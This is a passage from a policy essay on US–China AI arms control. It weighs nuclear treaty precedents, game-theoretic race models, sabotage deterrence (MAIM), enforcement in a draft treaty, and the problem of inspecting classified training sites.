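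Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, argued in 1969 for a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels." Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American advantage, and the Pentagon opposed a ban. In 1970 each side proposed a ban on terms that suited itself. The American version would have stopped flight tests, which the Soviet Union had not yet carried out, and required inspections. The Soviet version allowed tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up.

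Washington also misjudged how much time it had. In 1969 the US arms control agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its largest missile by 1978. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRV in August 1973 and began deploying MIRVed missiles in 1974, according to Kieninger, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. The United States had offered to freeze MIRVs on land-based missiles in the spring of 1973, when it had hundreds in place and the Soviet Union had none. The August test ended any chance that Moscow would agree.

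Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. Another article on the site (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) contends that he and his colleagues knew the consequences perfectly well. Kissinger defended the decision to go ahead with MIRVs in an essay for Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRV was the only funded program that could answer the Soviet buildup, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban.

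A leading power can get the most in exchange for its advantage while that advantage is large, but that is also when its officials are least willing to trade it. The MIRV case shows how quickly the chance to trade an advantage can pass, though it doesn't prove that Moscow would have accepted a fair ban in 1970. The Soviet Union conducted its first MIRV tests about five years after the first American ones, whereas the United States now leads in AI by months.

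Equal ceilings later became standard. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits. American officials had wanted China included in any successor, but China refused because its arsenal was far smaller.

### A model of an AI race

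Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a small mathematical model to ask how competition affects safety. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The higher it is, the less a team can gain by being careless.
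- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind a rival winning) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

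The effect of a close race is easiest to see when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

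s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, it accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it accepts a 90 percent chance. A leader that is far enough ahead can choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, each team knows every team's capability.

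| Teams, importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Each case is safest when teams don't know their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. But the last row shows that full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters less.

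These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertain information, varying levels of enmity between teams, and changes over time. The teams in their model also can't copy one another's work, share the prize or gain any military advantage before the race ends. Most importantly, the teams make no enforceable agreements, so the model describes what happens without a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let teams avoid that result.

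Agreements that start with openness could give both sides more reason to hurry. Under the staged route that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would share confidential information before negotiating a cap. The problem would arise if that information revealed a very close race and the cap never followed. The danger is smaller if the exchange also reduces hostility or if the limit takes effect soon afterward.

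### The American lead in late 2026

Amodei estimates that the American lead in models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The gap in chips is much larger. Chhabra (2025) told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best chips made in China and were produced in roughly a hundred times the quantity.

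Together, those figures would put the computing power of American-designed chips at about 400 times China's output. But that ratio covers only production, and Chinese laboratories also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and wants stricter controls. Still, the contrast between the two gaps suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of their chip shortage by using better methods and training on the output of American models.

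A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centers outside China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips. Such a slowdown may widen the American lead.

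China has advantages too. Chhabra reports that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, so electricity is unlikely to hold back its data centers. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by 2030.

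### The case for a lead and the case against freezing it

In the same interview, Amodei explained why he wanted the United States ahead. If it led by two years, it could use six months of that time to make its systems safe. If the two countries were level, each would have to fear both the other's unsafe AI and the other's domination, and neither could risk slowing down. The race model supports this reasoning, since a larger Δ allows a higher s. Chip controls appeal to Amodei because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to hurry.

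The policy could also fail in the model. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity between the two countries from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. The American officials who want to keep the lead have not proposed giving up any of it for safety.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have made cooperation harder. The essay traces them partly to "compute governance," the idea that governments can make AI safer by controlling access to chips. Researchers first proposed this to prevent misuse by anyone, and Washington then turned it against China. The essay, by an American analyst, probably goes too far in claiming that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to its military. Chhabra points to China's official policy of sharing commercial technology with the armed forces. But the essay's history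 of the controls helps explain why Beijing might distrust a treaty that counts chips and FLOP, since the United States has already used both to hold China back.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to develop AI. It opposes both technological monopolies and efforts to obstruct other countries' progress. In nuclear arms control, Chinese diplomats say that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Applied to AI, this principle would require the United States to give up some of its advantage before China accepts any limit.

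China also has a case for signing, similar to Katō's in 1921. If Beijing expects American chips to widen the gap before 2030, a limit would restrain the United States more than China. Under the Scher ceiling, a country with the chips to train a model with 10^27 FLOP would have no training advantage over a country that can train one with 10^24. This reasoning may explain the interest in AI arms control that Medeiros saw among China's leaders.

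### Which terms could both sides accept?

The possible terms distribute the losses differently.

| Terms | Main cost to the leader | Main cost to the trailing power | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side freezes at its own level | Cannot extend its lead | Stays behind | The MIRV freeze offered in 1973 |
| Equal ceiling below both, existing models stay | Cannot extend its lead | Keeps weaker models | None close |
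| Equal ceiling below both, larger models retired | Loses its lead in models | Loses its best models too | Washington's scrapping of battleships |
| Fixed ratio of chips | Must stop adding chips, or sell some | Accepts a lower number | The 5:5:3 ratio |
| Limits in stages | May have to act before it trusts its rival | May have to open up before its rival stops | The Baruch Plan |
| Shared access to permitted AI | Helps a rival | Depends on a rival | Peaceful nuclear technology |

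An equal ceiling well below both sides' present level is probably the easiest to defend in public, because neither country gets the smaller number and neither has to wait for the other to catch up. The two sides would then argue over existing models. Miotti's proposal to ban possession of models above the ceiling would remove the American advantage in existing models, but it would also take away systems that armed forces already use. A compromise might let both sides keep their existing models and let the trailing country train up to an agreed level, though American negotiators would have to trust China to stop there.

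Ratios make more sense for chips, because a cap on training leaves each country free to run as many copies of its models as its chips allow. The ratio of chips also affects how quickly a rival could respond if a country abandoned the treaty. With 100,000 H100s, that country could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. A rival with 60,000, the same 5:3 ratio Japan accepted in 1922, would need 19 days, so it could respond almost at once. A rival with 1,000 would need more than three years. A 5:3 ratio would therefore protect the weaker side much better than a 100:1 ratio, but the United States would have to let China acquire far more chips.

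The stages would need a better order than the Baruch Plan's. Stopping a training run is easier to reverse than destroying a bomb, so it should be easier for both countries to halt their largest runs on the day inspectors arrive, with neither having to disarm first. The leader could keep its existing models and chips until the checks had worked for a while, then give up more as each stage succeeded.

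Shared access could compensate the trailing power. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States might, for example, relax its export controls for Chinese data centers that accepted monitoring. But China could seize the chips from the inspectors. Baruch worried that a country might seize one of his authority's atomic plants and make a bomb within 12 months, but a large AI cluster could complete a forbidden training run in days.

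Letting China rent chips in another country would be safer for the United States because, as Amodei told Schneider, the United States can cut off access instantly. But China's military would have little use for those chips, since it would not send secret data to a foreign data center. Shared access could therefore compensate China's companies for accepting a limit more easily than it could compensate the military.

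### What would the other military powers get?

An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country could catch up in a couple of years if nobody enforced the limit globally. They expect the two countries to be powerful enough to bring in nearly everyone else by offering security benefits and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

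The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the largest test of this approach. It lets five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China) remain nuclear powers because they exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate toward nuclear disarmament.

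Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shows that states will accept unequal rules if they get something in return and believe the alternative is worse. But the countries that stayed out or left felt they needed the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea signed but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members without nuclear weapons also complain that the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament.

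The Scher ceiling is more equal than this, because it would stop the United States and China from training larger models too. But its exemption for existing models works like the 1967 cutoff, since only countries that had trained large models before the treaty would own them. Downloadable models reduce this inequality. Anyone can run DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a country could have models above the ceiling without training one. It would still lack the strongest closed models and the engineers who know how to build them.

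India would probably object the most. Its governments have long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory, and their refusal to sign it left India free to test nuclear weapons in 1998. India would see a Chinese veto over monitored training runs as worse than the treaty. Israel might find the ceiling itself easier to accept, because much of its military AI can run on smaller models, but it would have difficulty accepting inspection. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and keeps international inspectors out of its main nuclear site.

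Britain already depends on American missiles for its nuclear force and might accept a limit in exchange for assured access to American models. France built its own nuclear weapons to avoid that kind of dependence, and a limit would also restrict future models from Mistral, a French company. In 1922 France accepted a limit on capital ships of a third of the American tonnage, but in 1930 both France and Italy refused the main limits on smaller warships.

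Russia might lose little by accepting a ceiling, since sanctions make it hard to buy the chips for very large training runs. But it is used to negotiating with Washington as an equal, and it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, three years before that treaty expired. A seat on the Executive Council would meet Russia's demand for status, and the draft allows the council to grow. If each new member also received a veto, however, monitored training runs would be harder to approve, and the United States and China would have less reason to prefer the treaty to a private understanding.

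## Does fear of a rival's AI program make mutual limits more likely?

A government may accept an equal limit it dislikes if the limit also stops a rival's program. It might fear that the rival will build a powerful AI that obeys orders and use it to coerce other countries, or that the rival will build one that nobody can control, which would endanger everyone.

A government that fears a rival will build an AI that follows the rival's orders has as much reason to try to win the race as to end it. Fear of losing control of AI is a clearer reason for a mutual limit, because the government's own engineers could also lose control of the systems they build. But this will only persuade officials who believe their own program carries that risk. Officials who think only America's rivals are irresponsible, as the Pentagon's John Sherman did in 2023, will want limits that apply only to those rivals.

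### When winning is worth the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both fears in a model that extends the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Two states each choose between racing to build superintelligence and stopping until they can build it safely. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If that happens, both states lose an amount C.

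Racing also makes victory more likely, because precautions take time. Under one of the paper's settings, a state that races while an equally capable rival has stopped wins 82 percent of the time. Suppose C is 1, so that losing control is as bad as a safe victory is good. The lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1), or 0.57. The table gives one state's payoffs, calculated from the same formula. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

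| This state's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 0.28 each, although each would score 0.50 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to stop won't hold by itself here, because each side gains by breaking it. It can hold if each side would resume racing once it caught the other cheating. A cheater caught in time would be back in a two-sided race worth 0.28. If the chance of being caught in time is above about 24 percent, cheating yields less on average than the 0.50 from keeping the agreement. Catching a cheater in time would be hard, though, since a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in days.

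### When losing control matters more than winning

Now suppose that losing control is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. If both states race, each can expect to lose more than it gains, though the winner still comes out slightly ahead on average.

| This state's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state now prefers to stop if the other stops. It would still race against a racing rival, because racing then yields −0.33, slightly better than the −0.43 from stopping. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. Neither side wants to cheat, and each needs to know only that the other has really stopped, so reciprocity works mainly as reassurance. Inspectors would look for evidence of good faith as much as for violations.

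For two equal rivals, the formula produces this trust game when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Both race if C is lower. If C is higher, a state stops even when its rival keeps going, because racing too would only add to the danger. Its threat to resume is then not credible, so a less frightened rival could ignore it, and the state would have to find another way to stop the rival's program.

Agreement is harder when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is exactly as large as what its rival could gain by skipping precautions. The leader would stop at any value of C if the rival did too, but the rival would stop only if C were above about 3.2, because racing would raise its chance of victory from 18 percent to 50 percent. Sharing the benefits makes agreement easier. If the loser of a safe race still got 30 percent of what the winner got, two equal rivals could agree to stop once C exceeded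 0.8.

The model's assumption that a halt makes superintelligence completely safe favors stopping, because it leaves each state an even chance of a safe victory later. But the Scher draft might last for decades, and a government could doubt that it would ever win that victory. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each state as a single actor making one choice, whereas real governments can change course and face elections.

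### Not knowing which game the rival is playing

Nobody can measure C, and a government has to guess what its rival believes about it. If a state stops because it thinks both sides fear disaster, but the first table is correct and the rival races, it gets only 0.06. A state that assumes its rival is determined to win will race, and if both race under the second table, each gets −0.33 instead of the 0.50 it could have had.

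The more frightened a government is, the less confidence it needs that its rival will stop. With C at 5, it should stop if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that the rival will too. With C at 3 it needs 48 percent, and with C at 2 it needs 79 percent. Separate doubts also compound. Suppose a government with C at 3 sees a 60 percent chance that its rival shares its fears, and a 75 percent chance that such a rival would trust it enough to stop. Multiplied together, these give a 45 percent chance that the rival will stop, which is below the required 48 percent, so the government races even though both sides may have wanted the same agreement.

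A state's expressions of alarm about AI won't show whether it would accept mutual limits, because a state that wants to win also has good reason to sound alarmed so that its rival stops. Halting its own largest training runs in a way the rival can check would be more convincing, because doing so would set back a state that wants to win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence shows concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without thinking that the danger outweighs the benefit of winning the AI race. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in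 September 2026.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American officials who prepare for an all-out race could persuade China to start one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In nuclear strategy, mutual vulnerability deters an attack because the victim can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why this may not work in an AI race. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to carry out, has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and brings retaliation worth D if it fails. Striking pays only if the prize exceeds

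(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With a cost of 10, damage of 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 9,100. The paper assumes that whichever side first builds an obedient, human-level AI will dominate its rival in every field, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive, which casts doubt on that assumption. But a government that accepts the assumption will want to act before its rival finishes.

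In the March 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy," Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would threaten to disrupt any rival project that could give one state overwhelming dominance. The disruption would escalate from covert interference to open attack, giving the rival chances to back down. If each side expects its own bid for dominance to fail, it has little reason to try.

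In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics. They think states will be tempted to sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone endorses it, and that MAIM would make this temptation less dangerous. Governments would discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, agree on ways to check each other's projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing for conflict.

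### Could a threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Critics have asked what would trigger a response. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose to deter "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis worried that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years, and that earlier red lines would leave more time to respond.

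They also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But handing a company's research over to AI is harder to detect than an attack that takes down a power grid, because it can happen gradually and out of public view. Coding agents already do so much of AI engineering that Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback loop may have begun. If the red line is "fully automated" research, a government might not be able to tell when even its own companies had crossed it.

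Other states would find it even harder to judge a program's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for that reason. He also describes a hypothetical false alarm in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing project, wrongly concludes that China's AI program is surging ahead, and attacks the project.

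False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the red line in a given year. Intelligence agencies would notice 80 percent of the time if it did, and would wrongly raise the alarm 10 percent of the time if it didn't. About 70 percent of their alarms would then be false.

Poor information also creates pressure to strike early. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack its AI program may attack first, and the rival can reason the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that hidden progress and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which would have these problems even without MAIM. That is fair but incomplete, because a government that has threatened to sabotage dangerous projects has to act on a warning or lose credibility, while one that has made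 no such threat can wait for better evidence.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, raised a more basic problem. A state would lose its AI program whether it stopped voluntarily or was successfully attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined state toward less risky methods, make it spend money on protection, and expose its intentions if it refuses every offer to talk. These effects are useful but would slow or reveal a bid for dominance rather than prevent it. Deterring such a bid would require threatening something worse than the loss of the program, which brings back the risk of war.

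Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage would work at all. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that MAIM could be as reliable as nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. They think protecting data centers, software and chip supplies from a powerful state would take so long that a program that tried it would fall behind.

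Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with its nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless from outside. But they cite the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, since the United States risked nuclear war then to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. So the officials who best understand the danger of superintelligence may be more willing than others both to negotiate and to fight over it.

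### Enforcement in the Scher draft

The Scher draft treaty includes agreed steps meant to keep a suspicion from leading directly to an attack. According to MIRI's summary, states that understand the threat may otherwise take military action on their own, and the treaty is intended to give them alternatives.

Under Article XI of the draft, a member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can order an inspection at short notice. When the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions."

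Under Article XII, members should normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, they may use cyber operations, seize chips or destroy AI facilities by military force. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, limit harm to civilians, and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterward.

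The draft has a clearer trigger than MAIM because inspectors can count operations and chips, whereas nobody has agreed how to recognize a bid for dominance. But its timetable may be too slow for a large cluster. If an accused state took all five days to reply and another day to admit inspectors, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in those six days, some fifty times the training cap. Article XII lets members skip the early steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations," which could cover almost any serious violation.

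The draft also restricts how a member can respond to cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side deters the other from cheating by threatening to resume its own program. Under Article XV, a state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and other members may still attack any later attempt at superintelligence. A member that catches its rival cheating therefore has no lawful way to resume large training runs. Scher and colleagues designed these rules for governments that believe superintelligence would destroy everyone and would therefore see no point in resuming. A defense ministry that still thinks the race is worth winning would see the rules as removing its protection against a rival that cheats.

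### Would a nuclear power accept enforcement against its own military sites?

The United States and China might accept Article XII because they could expect it to apply mainly to others. Each has a veto on the Executive Council, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto over punishments, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

This protection is incomplete, because Article XII allows a single member to act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Council. If the United States believed that a Chinese army laboratory was training a forbidden model, it could attack and report its reasons. China would have promised in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The Council's later review would need both countries' agreement, so it would probably reach no verdict. The treaty would leave its two strongest members in a situation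 much like MAIM, with rules about how to conduct an attack but no neutral judge of whether it was justified.

It seems very unlikely that either country would keep such a promise. Officers who saw missiles hit a military data center, or found hostile software in it, could not be sure the attacker wanted only to stop a training run. The same site might also serve conventional forces or nuclear command. Even a government that trusted the attacker's explanation would look weak at home if it did nothing.

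The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite mostly involve weaker states. In 1998 a bombing campaign struck Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which did not stop its program.

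Scher and colleagues mention an alternative to bombing, in which each power installs switches in the other's monitored clusters that could shut them down permanently. This would be quicker and less deadly, but armed forces will want those clusters to run logistics and intelligence models in wartime, and few commanders would let an enemy turn them off. A government might accept the switches for commercial data centers and refuse them for military ones, which would exempt the armed forces from the strictest enforcement.

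A nuclear power is more likely to agree to milder penalties than to being bombed. It could accept extra monitoring after a suspicious event, a temporary shutdown of the chips in question, or automatic limits on buying new ones. The other side could also suspend its own obligations, as in most past arms control agreements between major powers. These penalties might not stop a government determined to build superintelligence.

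### Does the threat lead to talks or to hidden programs?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to cooperation. They argue that states able to damage each other's AI projects would rather agree on checks than live with constant alarms, and that a reluctant government might negotiate under pressure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues that includes Fearon's essay, Mueller considers three ways a state might avoid an attack on its AI program. It could threaten to retaliate, offer reassurance such as openness or shared technology, or protect and conceal the program so that an attack would probably fail. MAIM depends on states choosing reassurance, but the threat of attack does not by itself make them choose it.

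Iran responded in both ways. It put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, where it would be hard to bomb. In 2015, after Stuxnet and years of sanctions, it also accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from most of the UN sanctions. The offer of relief gave it a reason to negotiate. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and bombed Fordow in 2025, so other governments may conclude that accepting limits does not end the threat.

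A threat to sabotage a rival's AI program would therefore be more likely to produce talks if it came with a believable promise to leave a compliant program alone. Scher and colleagues think big secret government data centers probably don't exist yet, but hiding a dangerous program will become easier as training methods improve, so timing matters too.

The treaty's openness could also worry military planners, because members of the Scher coalition would declare the location of every large cluster, and a rival could use that list to choose targets. Arnold notes that the MAIM proposal even includes a suggestion to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians. But with fewer civilians at risk, leaders would find it easier to order an attack.

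Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. That might work for a commercial data center, but armed forces routinely guard, bury and hide important facilities, so protection reveals little about what a military plans to do. If companies' data centers became targets, a government would have good reason to move its most valuable training runs onto military bases. Threatening sabotage without offering mutual limits would then push AI development into the places inspectors would find hardest to enter.

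## Could a classified AI training program be inspected?

An inspector who can confirm that a military data center has not trained a forbidden model will probably learn other things there too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Governments often refuse inspections because a rival might also learn how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are rare, because a government honoring a limit could prove it by letting its rival inspect.

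### The tradeoff between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build a weapon and another state watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the watched state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded.
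- S is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater would forfeit.
- G is what a successful program would gain the cheater, compared with being punished.
- k is the program's cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 100, G is 300 and k is 10. If a secret program has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the other side needs at least a 38 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 71 percent. By this measure, limits on AI training would require very good detection, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in days.

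Inspections can also reveal too much. The watching state may then prefer to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces, rather than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is less than the most the watched state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon.

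Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It mostly blocked them at presidential palaces and at the offices of a security service that hid weapons programs and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Washington or Beijing could similarly misread a refusal to open a military data center to inspectors.

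Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have exposed how few supplies it had. The naval powers were able to limit battleships without inspectors because spies and reporters could watch the shipyards.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They infer motives from what officials wrote, and Soviet records are thinner than American and British ones. The tradeoff also doesn't explain every failure, since Japan left the naval treaties over the ratio of ships they allowed it, not inspection.

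The tradeoff is worst when the forbidden activity is quick and resembles permitted work, and when the site holds other secrets. This describes a military training cluster, where training looks from outside much like ordinary use of a model, and the same machines may hold intelligence files, cyber tools and war plans. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Negotiators on AI could reach a similar compromise, in which inspectors visit commercial data centers but not military ones.

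### How inspectors have worked around secrets

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty worked because the negotiators asked for narrower inspections. It let American inspectors monitor one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

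Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that could distinguish two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, by the neutrons from their warheads, although the missiles looked the same from outside. They point out that no comparable physical measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Checking a training limit requires a simpler measurement, a count of operations, but that is also hard to get from outside the machine.

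The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including a military base. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through a procedure called managed access. Its officials may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. They may also limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. If they withhold access, they must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

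Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention would only partly work for AI. Officials could cover server labels and screens while inspectors counted chips, but logging off the computers would hide the evidence the inspectors came for. The convention allows up to 108 hours between when inspectors arrive in the country and when they enter the site. Chemical residues can last longer than that, but an operator can copy a model elsewhere and erase the original in much less time.

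No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear retaliatory requests, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, but nobody has tested managed access in the kind of hostile search negotiators designed it for.

Checking a nuclear warhead is harder, because the radiation that proves it is real also reveals its design. Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. The warhead's owner has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure the owner hasn't rigged it to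 show green. Prototypes exist, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a warhead.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for applying these ideas to AI. Under this plan, inspectors must confirm that a site's account of its computing is true, that the declared work is legal, that the known chips have done no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere.

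Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four checks. The table lists their readiness estimates, along with what each layer would probably expose at a classified site.

| Layer | Likely exposure at a classified site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Little beyond pass or fail, unless someone hacks them | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
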